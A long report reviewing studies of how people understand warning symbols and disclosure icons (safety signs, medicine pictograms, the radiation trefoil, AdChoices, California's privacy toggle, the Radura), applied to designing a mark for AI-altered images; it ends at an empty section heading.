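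The best evidence on extra details comes from an experiment that varied the symbols themselves. *The use of contextual cues to improve warning symbol comprehension* (2013) compared three versions of each symbol with different amounts of informative detail. For example, one version of the biohazard symbol included a syringe. Researchers showed 100 adults aged 50 to 71 the symbols paired with right and wrong labels, and asked whether each label matched. People understood the most informative versions best, even though these were also the most complicated. The scores are probably too high because the wrong labels were unrelated to the symbols and easy to reject, but this applied to all three versions.

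This result is compatible with the advice to keep symbols simple. Details that give viewers a clue to the meaning help, and other details get in the way. Some of the clues worked only after people had learned what the symbol meant.

### Familiarity

Familiarity had the highest correlation with comprehension for warning signs. *The use of contextual cues to improve warning symbol comprehension* cites a 2004 study by Hancock and colleagues, which also found that people understand less familiar symbols less well.

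The correlations probably overstate the effect of familiarity, though. In the 2013 experiment, ordinary participants first rated the symbols for familiarity and complexity. They rated newly drawn symbols as highly familiar if the symbols were easy to understand, and complicated symbols as less complicated if the meaning was obvious. People seem to have difficulty separating "I have seen this before" from "I know what this means". The researchers therefore discarded the ratings and had three experts rate the symbols instead.

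Changes over time are better evidence. Collins and colleagues reported that the ring with a diagonal bar was not well understood in the United States around 1961, but by 1982 almost every worker in their test knew that it forbade smoking. They attributed the improvement to public exposure. In Turkey, 99% of Gungor's factory workers recognised the sign for an evacuation assembly point. Turkey lies in several earthquake zones, and these signs mark assembly points in public places as well as at work.

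People also understand a symbol better when they know the hazard or equipment it shows, even if they have never seen the symbol. In the American test, 80% of the workers fully understood a picture of ear protection, compared with about 48% of the people without factory experience, many of whom mistook it for ordinary headphones. By analogy, people who use AI to edit pictures may find it easier to guess what an AI mark refers to.

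People can also see a symbol for years and learn little about its meaning. The symbols for flammable materials, electricity, poison and radiation had long been on containers and trucks, but no more than about three quarters of the American workers gave a fully correct answer for the usual versions. Some of these symbols had often appeared next to words, which gave people who read the words little reason to look at the symbol. Collins and colleagues concluded that this kind of informal teaching "may not be particularly effective".

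### Age

Older adults often understand symbols less well than younger adults. Easterby and Hakiel reported this for consumer safety signs in 1981, and the researchers who added the syringe to the biohazard symbol have found it repeatedly when comparing people aged 55 to 70 with people aged 18 to 35. They suggest that it gets harder with age to ignore irrelevant details and to link two things that have no obvious connection.

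An arbitrary symbol requires that kind of link. When the researchers explained the symbols and described accidents connected with them, both younger and older adults improved. After this, how easy a symbol had been to guess no longer affected how well the younger adults did, but the older adults still did better with symbols that had an obvious meaning.

Part of the age difference may come from the tests. When people have to write down what a symbol means, those who find it harder to put things into words score lower even if they understand it. But older adults also did worse in a study that used yes-or-no questions to avoid this problem.

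In some groups, older people understand signs better. In the study that produced the correlations above, comprehension rose with age for all five types of sign (correlations of 0.23 to 0.91). It also rose with work experience (0.78 to 0.90), so the older people had probably just had longer to learn the signs. Mustapha, Mustapha and colleagues (2025) consider age and experience together in *Effect of age and driving experience on road sign comprehension*, a review of research from 2004 to 2024, and also list sign design among the factors that affect comprehension.

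Younger people can also know a symbol because of when they grew up. Only 20% of the American workers understood "Mr. Yuk", a face that warns children of poison, even when partly correct answers counted. In the group without factory experience, who were generally younger, 53% understood it. Collins and colleagues suspected that some of this group had seen the television campaign that taught children what the face meant. A mark for AI-made content could produce a similar gap if young people see it every day on social media and older people rarely do.

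### Hazards that nobody can see

The symbols that scored lowest in the American test stand for things that are invisible or have no typical appearance. The designers of the biohazard symbol deliberately chose a meaningless shape that was unique and easy to remember, so that people could learn what it meant. Few people learn it without being taught. UK research found that only one in five consumers understood it, according to FMLink's *Many people don't understand emergency signs, UK research finds*.

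Training can make a large difference to how well people understand safety symbols. In the malaria test study, *Assessment of the knowledge of graphical symbols*, Cuban participants who had recently had biosafety training did best on the biohazard symbol. The radiation trefoil was fully clear to 59% of the American workers and 30% of the people without factory experience. Among Gungor's Turkish workers, 94% chose its correct meaning on an easier, multiple-choice test, but 84% had also had training on safety signs at work.

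The same difficulty affects messages unrelated to danger. *Evaluation of pharmaceutical pictogram comprehension among adults in the Philippines* tested 108 medicine pictograms on 52 adults, and only 17 reached 85% comprehension. All 52 understood "wash hands", which is easy to show as an action. Nobody understood the pictogram for "Are you taking any other medicines?". A drawing can show pills, but it is hard to draw a question or the idea of "other".

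In the malaria test study, people generally understood the umbrella that means "keep dry", but fewer than half understood the symbol for "date of manufacture", even with a date next to it. The date symbol is closer to an AI mark, because both tell people a fact about an object's past.

None of these tests included an AI mark, but they suggest that a purely pictorial symbol for "AI altered this picture" would probably get a low score from people who had never seen it, unless words or training came with it. An abstract shape would probably do worst. People who know the abbreviation can read the letters "AI" in the EU icons, but they still have to work out what the letters refer to.

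### The skull and crossbones

Many people can recognise a symbol as a sign of danger even when few can say what the danger is. The skull and crossbones officially means "toxic material", but only 22.5% of the Turkish workers in Gungor's study chose that answer, while 73% chose "danger of death". For decades, almost all electrical panel covers in Turkey carried a skull with the words "Danger of death", and Gungor suggests that people learned this more general meaning from them.

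Far fewer Americans missed the official meaning, but those who did made a similar mistake. Of the workers, 75% wrote that the skull meant poison, and most of the others wrote something about danger or death. Collins and colleagues noted that the skull would pass the 85% mark if the judges accepted those answers. The skull also seems to signal how serious a hazard is. In *Cultural Ergonomics in Ghana, West Africa*, Smith-Jackson and Essuman-Johnson (2002) studied how workers in Ghana perceived six hazard symbols. The skull was the only one whose perceived meaning did not differ widely from the intended one.

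The Turkish workers who answered "danger of death" understood the symbol well enough if it is only meant to keep people away from a cupboard. But people who work with what is in the cupboard need to know that it is poisonous, because the precautions for poison differ from those for electricity. The test also exaggerated the failure by making people choose between two answers that are both true of a deadly poison.

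An AI mark could produce the same pattern. Most viewers of the apartment photograph might recognise that the mark had something to do with AI, but few might know whether AI had added a sofa or generated the whole room.

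## How have symbols been misread, and why do they fail across cultures?

People who misread a symbol may be sure they have understood it. *Is three the magic number?* (Jamson and Mrozek, 2016), a survey of drivers in three countries, describes earlier research in which drivers who thought a road sign meant the opposite of what it meant answered faster than those who made slight errors.

### A pregnancy warning taken for birth control

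The acne drug Accutane can cause severe defects of the brain, heart and face in unborn children. In 2001 its packaging carried a written warning and a symbol showing the silhouette of a pregnant woman under a red circle with a slash through it. Women were supposed to understand that they must not take the drug while pregnant or become pregnant while taking it.

Researchers asked 97 women of childbearing age what the symbol meant and published the answers in the journal *Teratology*. According to HealthDay's *A Dangerous Misconception* (2001), a news report on the study, only 21% readily gave the intended meaning. More than a quarter thought the drug was a form of birth control, 24% thought the symbol meant the package contained some kind of medicine, and 7% did not know. *Continuing Need to Prevent Exposures During Pregnancy* (2001), a press release from the US Centers for Disease Control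 and Prevention, gives the share who mentioned birth control as one third. The two accounts may count the answers differently.

The women who thought of birth control must have recognised both the pregnant woman and the slash. They correctly worked out "no pregnancy", but took it as a description of what the drug does instead of an instruction to the person taking it. This is a reasonable guess, since some pills do prevent pregnancy. It is also about the most dangerous mistake possible, because a woman who believed it might take Accutane as her only contraceptive. Almost four in ten of the women could think of situations in which people might share the drug, so a box could easily reach someone who had never spoken to the prescribing doctor.

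Hoffmann-La Roche, the manufacturer, replied that its own data showed the symbol was "very clear and well-recognized". The women in the study were not Accutane patients, and CDC accepted that the symbol could remind patients of what a doctor had already told them. The study is therefore better evidence about people who see the symbol without an explanation than about patients who have had one. It also cannot show how many of the more than 2,000 exposed pregnancies reported to the US drug regulator by March 2000 resulted from misreading the symbol.

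A similar story from the French wine trade has much weaker support. *How the alcohol industry fought against pregnancy warning labels in France*, an analysis of press coverage, quotes a 2009 newspaper article in which someone from the trade claims that Chinese customers saw the pregnancy logo on bottles and thought the wine was a contraceptive. The story is unverified, and the industry was using it to argue against the label.

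France has also put a pregnancy pictogram on medicine boxes since 2017. This could do a different kind of harm if it led women with epilepsy to stop taking drugs they need. The study *Did the French pregnancy pictogram change antiseizure medication use during pregnancy?* found no rise in the number of women who stopped treatment. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show that women understood the pictogram, because doctors and pharmacists also influence what pregnant women take, and French authorities separately restricted valproate, one of the riskiest of these drugs, from 2018.

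### Poisoned seed grain in Iraq

Between September and early December 1971, Iraq received and distributed about 73,000 tonnes of wheat and 22,000 tonnes of barley treated with mercury compounds to protect it from fungus. The grain was for planting, but farming families baked bread with it. The first patients reached hospital on 21 December. By 27 March 1972, hospitals had admitted 6,148 people, and 452 of them had died, according to the World Health Organization's *Conference on Intoxication Due to Alkylmercury Treated Seed* (1974). These figures leave out people who never reached a hospital.

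EBSCO's *Fungicide-Tainted Grain Poisons Thousands of Iraqis*, a reference article written long after the events, says the grain carried warnings in the form of a red dye, the word "poison" in English or Spanish, and a skull and crossbones. The barley came from the United States, and the wheat came from the United States, Canada or Mexico (its origin was disputed), which could explain the two languages. Most of the farmers were illiterate, and those who could read would mostly have needed the warning in Arabic or Kurdish.

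The words clearly failed, but it is harder to know how the farmers interpreted the skull and the dye. Red dye works as a warning only for people who have learned what it means. A skull suggests death to many people, but the farmers needed to know that the grain was safe to plant and deadly to eat. Neither a skull nor a colour can express that distinction, and the farmers had every reason to think of wheat as food.

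Iraq had already had two such outbreaks, with about 200 cases and 70 deaths in 1955 and about 1,000 cases and 200 deaths in 1960. In discussion at the 1974 conference in Baghdad, experts emphasized restricting these mercury compounds rather than improving the label. They wanted the compounds used only on small stocks of new seed varieties, which growers use to breed more seed, so that farmers would receive no grain treated with them.

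### The radiation trefoil and its supplement

Scientists at the University of California's radiation laboratory in Berkeley drew the trefoil in 1946. One of them later wrote that it was supposed to represent activity coming from an atom. At first, radioactive materials were mostly kept in places such as national laboratories, where people who could get near them learned what the trefoil meant. Hospitals and industry later began using these materials all over the world, and untrained people began to come across them.

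In 2000, a scrap collector in Thailand found a discarded cobalt-60 source from a cancer treatment machine. The IAEA Bulletin (2007), the magazine of the International Atomic Energy Agency, calls him "Aroon". The source carried the correct radiation warning symbol, but he did not recognise it and saw only metal he could sell. He died of radiation exposure.

The agency spent five years looking for a better warning. It found that 6% of the people it asked in India, Brazil and Kenya recognised the trefoil, compared with 59% of the American factory workers in the 1982 test. Designers drew 50 candidates and showed them to pupils from more than 80 countries at an international school in Vienna. Many of the children saw the trefoil as a harmless object, such as a propeller. They took the yellow background to mean "watch out" but not "danger".

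The agency narrowed the candidates to five, and its member states checked them for unwelcome religious, cultural or historical associations. The polling company Gallup then tested them on 1,650 people in 11 countries: Brazil, China, India, Kenya, Mexico, Morocco, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Thailand, Ukraine and the United States. IAEA's *New Symbol Launched to Warn Public About Radiation Dangers* (2007) gives the same figures, which average 150 people per country.

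People immediately saw that the symbols meant something bad, but did not know what. Many thought of AIDS, electricity, poisons or traffic. The winning design was a red triangle containing a trefoil giving off waves, a skull and crossbones, and a person running away. The IAEA Bulletin reports no major differences by country, sex, age or education. Neither of the agency's accounts gives a comprehension score for the winning design, so it is unclear whether it would reach the 67% or 85% pass mark.

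The standard that adopted the design, ISO's *Ionizing-radiation warning* (2007), keeps the trefoil and adds the new symbol only to sources that could kill or seriously injure someone. Manufacturers should place it under the device's cover if possible, where only someone taking the device apart would see it. Some companies had feared that a more frightening symbol would turn the public against everything radioactive, and limiting its use helped persuade them to accept it.

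The designers got their message across in many countries by asking the new symbol only to make people leave, not to explain the hazard. Carolyn Mac Kenzie, the agency's radiation specialist, said, "We can't teach the world about radiation". A person who runs because they expect an electric shock is just as safe. The designers of an AI mark cannot make the same compromise, because a buyer who senses only that something is wrong with the apartment photograph has not learned that AI was used, and may distrust a picture in which AI added only a sofa.

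### Slashes, crosses and picture sequences

Some drawings fail because they use conventions that viewers have never learned. For *Pictograms for conveying medicine instructions* (2004), the South African pharmacy researchers Dowse and Ehlers interviewed 304 people from eight language groups, none of whom had more than seven years of schooling. Each person saw 46 drawings without explanation. Half came from a US collection, and half were local drawings of the same instructions. Only 2 of the 23 US drawings reached 85% comprehension, compared with 12 of the 23 local ones.

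| Instruction | US drawing | Local drawing | Main changes in the local drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not store near heat or in sunlight | 10% | 52% | A sun and a fire replaced an abstract sign for heat |
| Do not drink alcohol with this medicine | 51% | 84% | Bottles and a beer carton replaced glasses |
| Do not take with meals | 62% | 87% | A bowl of food and a spoon replaced an empty plate with cutlery |
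| Take four times a day | 80% | 94% | Clocks |
| Place drops in the ear | 53% | 95% | More of the body, and an arrow |

The US drawings used a single slash to forbid something, as road signs do. People with little schooling often ignored the slash, or thought it was part of the picture and divided it into two halves. Anyone who overlooks the slash sees an instruction to do what it forbids. Wrong answers to the "do not" drawings included taking the medicine with food and drinking alcohol before taking it.

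The local drawings used a cross instead and generally made the prohibition clearer, but they also differed in other ways, so the cross may not be the only reason. *Ability to understand and correctly follow HIV self‐test kit instructions for use*, a study in Malawi and Zambia, gives some support for the cross. Over half the participants preferred two crossed red lines to the single line in the instructions, because warning signs in their countries use crossed lines.

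A cross can also mislead people. On the border between Myanmar and Thailand, researchers discussed posters about folic acid, a vitamin that helps to prevent birth defects, with groups of migrant women. One poster was meant to show that not taking the pills is risky. It showed pills leading to a healthy baby, and the same pills crossed out leading to an unhealthy baby. Some women thought the two pictures showed different pills, one good and one harmful. *I can't read and don't understand* reports that 15 of 66 comments about taking pills linked them to a bad outcome, and that both women who could read and women who could not made this mistake.

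People who know the prohibition sign do not understand every message that uses it. In *A comparative investigation of machine learning algorithms for predicting safety signs comprehension*, the study behind the correlations in the previous section, participants scored 89% on "no smoking" but 17% on "do not use this lift".

Sequences of pictures cause other difficulties. One common worry is that people who read from right to left will reverse them. Dowse and Ehlers documented a more basic problem with the US drawing for "take four times a day", which had four parts. Some people who had never been to school did not know to read the parts from left to right, and others saw one continuous picture. Some took the drawing literally and said they should take the tablets when they saw the sun and the moon, so they would have skipped a dose on a cloudy day. For "do not take with meals", some people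 could name a hand and a plate but could not connect the two.

Schooling significantly affected the scores for half of the 46 drawings. The differences between language groups formed no clear pattern, and Dowse and Ehlers concluded that results from one African language group also apply to others in South Africa. This seems truer of overall scores than of individual drawings. For example, 90% of the Venda speakers but only 32% of the Xhosa speakers understood the local drawing about heat, although the researchers had developed the local drawings with Xhosa speakers.

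An explanation can make up for much of this. In a smaller study, *The evaluation of pharmaceutical pictograms in a low-literate South African population*, Dowse and Ehlers told 46 Xhosa speakers what the drawings meant and tested them again three weeks later. In the second test, 20 of the 23 local drawings reached 85% comprehension but only 11 of the US ones did, so the unfamiliar drawings were harder to remember as well as to guess.

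### Symbols that already mean something else

People may misread a symbol because they know a similar sign with a different meaning. Smith-Jackson and Essuman-Johnson asked 31 workers and traders in the Ghanaian cities of Accra and Tema what six hazard symbols would mean to them on a sign, label or product. Most could not interpret the lightning bolt in a triangle, but 16% thought it warned of a rough or winding road. The researchers later noticed that many Ghanaian road signs use an S-shaped line to warn of bends.

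The workers did best on the skull, which 81% associated with danger, poison or death. Fewer understood the circle with a slash (58%), and 29% could not say what it meant. Only 38% associated an exclamation mark in a triangle with a warning.

"Mr. Yuk", the American poison warning, did much worse, with only 10% connecting it with danger. The researchers were more worried by the 22% who gave answers they considered positive, such as that the product was good to eat. The 22% was seven people, and two of them said only that they saw the face of a cow, but even five such answers are alarming for a poison warning. *Cultural Differences in Risk Perception*, which compared participants from the United States and Ghana, also recommends the skull over Mr. Yuk for Ghana.

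The skull is also misread. Only 22.5% of the Turkish workers chose its official meaning, and some took it to mean "danger of death". *Safety sign comprehension of fiberboard industry employees* cites another study in which the same sign scored 92.5%. Designers therefore cannot assume that a symbol understood in one place will be understood in another, even if it is among the best-known warnings in the world.

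Pictures of everyday objects can also mean different things to different people. Over half of the participants in Malawi and Zambia misread a picture of cutlery that was meant to refer to eating. Some thought it warned them not to cut themselves, and others thought it told them not to open the test kit with a knife or fork. One participant pointed out that most Malawians do not use forks. Over half of the participants still followed the instruction correctly, because they could combine the picture with the words and common sense.

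### How much the country matters

Road signs are useful for comparing countries because many governments agreed on common signs in the Vienna Convention of 1968. Individual countries have since added and dropped signs, and some details still differ. For example, warning triangles have a white background in Germany and the United Kingdom but a yellow one in Poland.

Shinar, Dewar and colleagues (2003), in *Traffic sign symbol comprehension*, tested drivers in Canada, Finland, Israel and Poland. In each country they included novices, students, tourists, older drivers and drivers with a record of problems. Comprehension varied widely between signs, countries and these groups. People best understood signs that followed general design principles, such as using standard colours and shapes or showing a bend in the direction the road turns.

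Jamson and Mrozek asked 127 people in Germany, Poland and the United Kingdom to write down the meaning of 31 European signs, including 13 that none of the three countries uses. The Germans gave fully correct answers 61% of the time, the Poles 63% and the British 50%. The overall rate was 59%, which the researchers considered similar to the result of Shinar and colleagues. Scores varied far more by sign than by country, ranging from 4% to 99% for individual signs. The samples were small, with about 30 people each from Poland and the United Kingdom, and the researchers recruited participants through social media.

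British drivers had driven abroad less, but how often people drove abroad did not predict their scores. Standard shapes and colours helped most. Signs whose pictures drew on a common association, such as a group of buildings for a built-up area, had no advantage. This suggests that using the same AI label across platforms may matter more than finding a clever image. But road users have decades of practice with standard signs, which nobody yet has with an AI mark.

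Better design can make signs easier to understand in several countries at once. In *Ergonomic Design Improves Cross-Cultural Road Sign Comprehension*, Ben-Bassat, Shinar and colleagues tested 24 conventional signs and 32 redesigned ones on 805 drivers in Canada, Finland, Israel, Poland and South Africa. More drivers understood the redesigned signs in every country, and they recognised them faster. Experts' ratings of the designs in an earlier study had a correlation of 0.61 with comprehension, which accounts for about 37% of the variation in scores. Such ratings are useful for choosing candidates but can't replace a test.

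A medicine pictogram's test result in one country can be a poor guide to how well people understand it in another. The US pictogram for putting drops in the ear was understood by 53% of the South Africans. *Evaluation of pharmaceutical pictogram comprehension among adults in the Philippines* found that 44 of 52 people (85%) understood it, one fewer than it needed to pass. The Filipinos may have had more schooling, so national culture may not explain the gap.

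Pictograms about intimate parts of the body scored poorly in both studies. Dowse and Ehlers noticed that people were embarrassed and hurried on to the next drawing, so the scores may understate how many understood them.

Average comprehension often differs less between countries than between symbols, or between people with and without schooling or training. But a local meaning can make a particular symbol fail in a particular place. Testers would miss this if they averaged the results for many symbols or tested one symbol in a few similar countries.

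### Which problems could affect the letters "AI"

The women had to guess whether the "no pregnancy" symbol on the box described the drug or gave an instruction, because nothing in the symbol showed which. A person who sees "AI" on the apartment photograph has to make the same kind of guess, because the letters could describe the picture or offer a tool.

The trefoil's main weakness is that few people have learned what it means. The letters "AI" have less of this problem because they abbreviate a familiar term. *Testing of Candidate Icons to Identify Acetaminophen-Containing Medicines* supports the use of recognisable letters. Icons with "Ac", "Ace" or "Acm" generally conveyed that a medicine contained acetaminophen (paracetamol) better than an abstract design did. "APAP", which abbreviates the full chemical name, also did badly because people did not connect it with the word "acetaminophen".

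Competing meanings are likely to be a bigger problem on a screen than on a factory wall, since apps already use the letters "AI" for their own features. The competing sign in Ghana stood along the roads, but a competing use of "AI" may appear in the same app, a few centimetres from the label. The letters can also have different meanings in other languages.

Literacy matters more for this mark than for a drawing, because someone who cannot read Latin letters has no picture to interpret. An English word such as "MODIFIED" would be no more useful to them than "poison" was to most of the Iraqi farmers. Unlike with a sack of grain, people could tap a label on a screen for an explanation in their own language or hear it read aloud. This would help only those who suspected that the mark meant something.

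Words can also mislead people who read them easily. According to *How Teens in Washington State Make Sense of Cannabis Edibles Warning Labels*, American teenagers who saw a "Not For Kids" symbol on cannabis products thought it referred to children under about 11 or 13, or even to toddlers, and not to themselves. They took "kids" to mean younger children than the designers intended. People could also take "modified" too narrowly, for instance by assuming that it means only a change of colour.

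Reading order matters for the "before" and "after" photographs that some property listings require, though it hardly matters for a single mark. If only the order of the pictures showed which was the original, a buyer who read them in the opposite direction might think that AI had emptied a furnished room, when it had furnished an empty one. A label on the altered picture would avoid this.

The EU icons have no slash to overlook. But designers might create a badge for content made without AI by crossing out the letters. People who ignored the line, as some of the South Africans did, would then mistake a photograph with this badge for an AI picture.

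## How well did earlier marks that disclose origin or processing work?

Marks that disclose how something was made or chosen have mostly worked badly unless words came with them. A company may also gain when customers misread such a mark, whereas a factory owner gains nothing when workers misread a safety sign such as a radiation warning.

### AdChoices: why you are seeing this advertisement

The AdChoices icon is a blue triangle with a lowercase "i" inside. The Digital Advertising Alliance, a US industry body, has required its members since 2010 to place it, with an approved phrase, above advertisements that they target by tracking people's browsing. People who click on it can opt out of this targeting. They therefore need to understand from the icon both that someone chose the advertisement because of their browsing and that they can stop this.

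Before the advertising industry settled on "AdChoices", Future of Privacy Forum's *Online Behavioral Advertising "Icon" Study* tested two symbols and seven phrases by showing 2,604 American adults one symbol with one phrase each. The choice of symbol made very little difference. People understood "Why did I get this ad?" and "Interest based ads" best. "AdChoice" did less well, although it sometimes led fewer people to agree with false statements. The researchers doubted that even the best phrases communicated well enough without public education.

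In August 2011 a team at Carnegie Mellon University interviewed 48 people without a technical background from the Pittsburgh area. Of these, 25 had never seen the AdChoices icon, according to ClickZ's *AdChoices Icon Under Scrutiny as DAA Seeks New Director* (2012). *Smart, Useful, Scary, Creepy* (Ur, Leon and colleagues, 2012), which published the interviews, reports that some thought clicking the icon would express interest in the product or let them buy advertising space. None realised that it led to an opt-out page, according to *Privacy Tool User Studies* (2012), a briefing by Lorrie Faith Cranor, who led much of this research.

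A larger experiment followed in December 2011. Leon, Cranshaw and colleagues (2012), in *What Do Online Behavioral Advertising Disclosures Communicate to Users?*, recruited 1,505 people for what looked like a survey of internet use and had them browse web pages with advertisements. Half of them later remembered the advertisements, but only 12% correctly remembered the phrase attached to them. The researchers then showed people the disclosure again and asked how likely various results of a click were. Cranor (2022), in *Business and Consumer Interactions*, gives the shares who agreed with each statement for two of the phrases:

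| What would happen after a click? | "AdChoices" | "Configure ad preferences" |
|---|---|---|
| More advertisements would pop up (false) | 56% | 42% |
| A page would offer advertising space for sale (false) | 45% | 15% |
| A page would let me opt out of tailored advertisements (true) | 27% | 50% |

People could agree with several statements, and the 45% would probably have been lower with an open question. But agreement with the same statements varied widely between phrases, so the wording clearly mattered. "Sponsor ads", which the researchers included only for comparison, also led 45% of people to think of advertising space for sale. MediaPost reported that the researchers called "AdChoices" a "meaningless contraction" that people might take for a brand.

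An icon can work better with a full sentence beside it. *Online Behavioral Advertising* (2025), a research review, describes a 2013 experiment by Van Noort, Smit and Voorveld in which a behavioral advertising icon increased awareness and understanding when the words "This ad is based on your surfing behavior" appeared beside it.

Another problem is that the icon is small and often missing. Stanford CIS (2011), a research centre at Stanford University, measured it at about 13 by 13 pixels and found it on only 58 of 512 third-party advertisements (11.3%). *Endorsements on Social Media* (Mathur et al., 2018) reports that people in a later test could not find and click the icon on phones.

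### What years of use did for AdChoices

AdChoices has been in use for about 16 years, long enough to show whether people learn a disclosure mark by seeing it. Cranor (2013) recalls in *Privacy Notice and Choice in Practice* that by late 2011 the Alliance's former director was claiming the mark appeared more than 10 billion times a day.

Recognition has grown in some countries. TRUSTe and EDAA's *European Advertising Consumer Research Report 2016* (2016) surveyed over 15,000 adults in 15 countries and was paid for by organisations that run the programme. It reports that recognition of the icon with its text in Great Britain rose from 13% in 2012 to 34% in 2016. Understanding was much lower. When people who had seen the icon were given eight possible answers, including "Don't know", only 9% to 33%, depending on the country, chose "Click to manage your privacy preferences".

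In that survey, people did not always understand the icon better in countries where more of them recognized it. Portugal had the highest share of people who recognized the icon, at 59%, but was not among the five countries where people understood it best. Germany was among those five, although only 126 of 1,077 Germans said they had seen the icon. In Poland and Greece, the share of people giving the right answer rose from 8% in 2015 to 17% and 16% a year later, but two years are too few to show a lasting trend.

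Estimates of how many Americans recognize the AdChoices icon vary with who asks and how. In 2012, one in five of 1,503 Americans surveyed said they had noticed it, according to MediaPost's *20% Of Web Users Notice Behavioral-Advertising Icons*. Nearly eight years after the icon's launch, a poll described in MediaPost's *Study Finds Few Americans Choose AdChoices, Know It Even Exists* found that 33% were familiar with AdChoices. Habib, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Toggles, Dollar Signs, and Triangles*, tested 280 people at about the turn of 2020, and only 40 (14.3%) remembered seeing the icon. Just over half expected it to give them more information about something, and six expected choices about targeted advertising.

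The industry's own figures are far higher. In the Digital Advertising Alliance's *AdChoices Consumer Awareness and Attitudes Survey* (2026), 85% of 1,003 American adults said they recognised the icon, and 58% chose its correct meaning. Another 21% chose the answer that it helps people buy advertisements, and 21% chose the answer that it replaces the current advertisement.

The 58% probably overstates how many people understood the icon, because the question offered only three answers and no "don't know" option. If 37% of people knew the meaning and the other 63% guessed at random, 21% of all respondents would pick each answer by guessing. The correct answer would then get 58% and each wrong one 21%, as in the survey. Other mixtures of knowledge and guessing could give the same result, so the survey does not show that most Americans understand the icon after 16 years.

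The icon can also make people trust a company more. In the 2026 survey, 78% said it would increase their trust in an advertiser, although the survey did not offer "no difference" as an answer. In Europe, where the question was about the brand being advertised, the share ranged from just over 20% to 66%. An advertiser thus gains some trust by displaying an opt-out that few people know how to use. People who fear that a click will bring more advertisements also have a reason to leave the targeting on.

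### California's privacy icon

Since January 2020, the California Consumer Privacy Act has let residents tell companies not to sell their personal information. The first draft of the rules required a link reading "Do Not Sell My Personal Information" or a shorter version, and allowed an optional logo that nobody had yet designed. Habib and colleagues developed candidate logos and tested them with people recruited online.

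One study of privacy icons started with 11 drawings for three ideas: making a choice, opting out, and stopping the sale of data. In the first test, 240 people each saw one of these drawings or an icon the advertising industry already used. Half saw it without words, and most of the drawings failed to convey their meaning to this group. People saw a folder with an arrow coming out of it as a folder or an email, and a dollar sign on a stop sign made them think of payments.

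The crossed-out dollar sign is the clearest example of a symbol that people like but misread. People who saw it without the link text most often thought it meant that something was free or that the site did not take cash. In the second test, only one person in that group took it to mean that selling was not allowed. But when people saw all the candidates and knew that the intended meaning was "do not sell my personal information", they chose this drawing most often. Preference was a poor guide to understanding here, as it was with the factory workers' favourite drawing for foot protection.

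The best candidate was a blue oval, split by a line, with a tick on one side and a cross on the other. It resembles a *toggle*, the on-off switch in phone settings. When it appeared without words, people generally understood that it was about accepting or declining something, but not that the choice concerned privacy.

### What the words added

Habib and colleagues next showed 1,468 people 23 combinations of icons and phrases on the page of an invented shoe shop. Of the people who saw the toggle icon with "Privacy Options", 93.4% expected choices about how the site used their information. The same phrase did almost as well with a different icon or with none, so the words conveyed most of the meaning.

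Some words were also misleading. When the phrase was "Personal Info Choices", 16.7% of people thought of profile settings for buying shoes, such as their shoe size. A general phrase can take on a meaning from the page around it, so "modified" in an advertisement for a renovated apartment could be taken to refer to the renovation.

In February 2020 the state's attorney general proposed an icon similar to the researchers' toggle, but red and closer to a real phone switch. In a test of 421 people, 28.4% of those who saw the attorney general's version took it for a working switch set to "do not sell" and thought a click would allow the site to sell their data, the opposite of its purpose. With the researchers' version, 7.3% made this mistake. The attorney general removed the icon from the next draft.

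The attorney general then asked the team to test four more designs, and *CCPA Opt-Out Icon Testing* (Cranor, Habib and colleagues, 2020) reports the results from 1,002 Californians. Of those who saw only the words "Do Not Sell My Personal Information", 64% knew what a click would do. With an icon added, the share was between 56% and 59%. Each group had about 200 people, so the gap could be due to chance, but none of the icons improved understanding.

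The icons helped people notice the link. The researchers directed everyone's attention to a nearby line on the page, then hid the page and asked whether it had offered a way to stop the sale of data. Of those who had seen the words alone, 31% could describe the link, compared with 38% to 52% of those who had also seen an icon. A price tag icon worked best for this, but people rated it the worst of the four at conveying the message.

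The words with the price tag would do worse on a comprehension test than the words alone, but they might still inform more people. If those who notice a mark understand it as often as everyone else, the words alone would reach about 20% of people (31% of 64%), while the words with the price tag would reach at least 29% (52% of 56%). This is only a rough estimate, because the researchers measured noticing and understanding separately, but it shows why an AI mark needs to be tested for both. A small word in the corner of the apartment photograph may be clear to everyone who reads it, but many viewers may not notice it.

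In December 2020 the regulator recommended placing the researchers' blue toggle next to the words "Do Not Sell My Personal Information", although another combination had worked better. In the shoe shop experiment, 40.0% of the people who saw the recommended pairing thought a click would definitely or probably give the site permission to sell their data. Few people had mentioned this in their own words, so the question may have suggested it, but adding the toggle to the words made the mistake more likely.

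*The importance of iconography and text*, from the University of Michigan School of Information, presents the collaboration as a possible model for making policy. The collaboration stopped a misleading design within weeks, but adoption was harder to achieve. In a March 2022 talk, Cranor described the toggle as a standard icon that companies had not widely adopted, so people had little chance to learn it.

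### The Radura on irradiated food

Food producers can expose food to radiation to kill bacteria and extend its shelf life. This does not make the food radioactive. Treated food usually looks like any other food, so shoppers depend on a label to identify it. The international symbol for the treatment, the *Radura*, is a stylised plant inside a broken circle. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Becoming Aware of Radiation Sources*, the petals stand for the food, the central circle for the radiation source and the broken circle for the rays.

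*Perception and view of consumers on food irradiation and the Radura symbol* (Dinten, Valenzuela and colleagues, 2011) reports a survey of 497 people in Santiago, Chile, in which 95.8% did not know the Radura, the symbol that marks irradiated food. Even so, 55.8% said they would buy irradiated food because of the symbol, saying it gave them a feeling of confidence and safety.

These people had mistaken a disclosure for something like a quality seal. Proper irradiation does make food safer, so their confidence had some basis, but most of them had learned nothing from the symbol about what had happened to the food. In the same survey, 46% believed that "irradiated" meant "radioactive", so some of the people who liked the plant in the symbol might have put the food back if they had read the word.

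The plant in the Radura could also suggest that food is natural or organic. The Chilean answers support this only indirectly, because believing a product is safe is different from believing it is natural. In the US, producers must print "Treated with Radiation" or "Treated by Irradiation" with the symbol, which should make either mistake less likely. Food that only contains an irradiated ingredient, such as a spice, needs no label, so a product without the Radura may still contain irradiated ingredients.

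People show little sign of having learned more about irradiation over time. Food Safety News' *Review reveals growing support for food irradiation* (2025) describes an analysis of 27 studies with 24,474 people in 15 countries. Acceptance of irradiated food rose from 33% in 1992 to 67% in 2024, while familiarity with the technology stayed at around 50%. These figures are about irradiation itself, not its symbol, but they show that the public can become more comfortable with a process without knowing more about it. Rising acceptance of labelled AI pictures would therefore be poor evidence that people understand the label.

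### Plastics, product placement and retouched bodies

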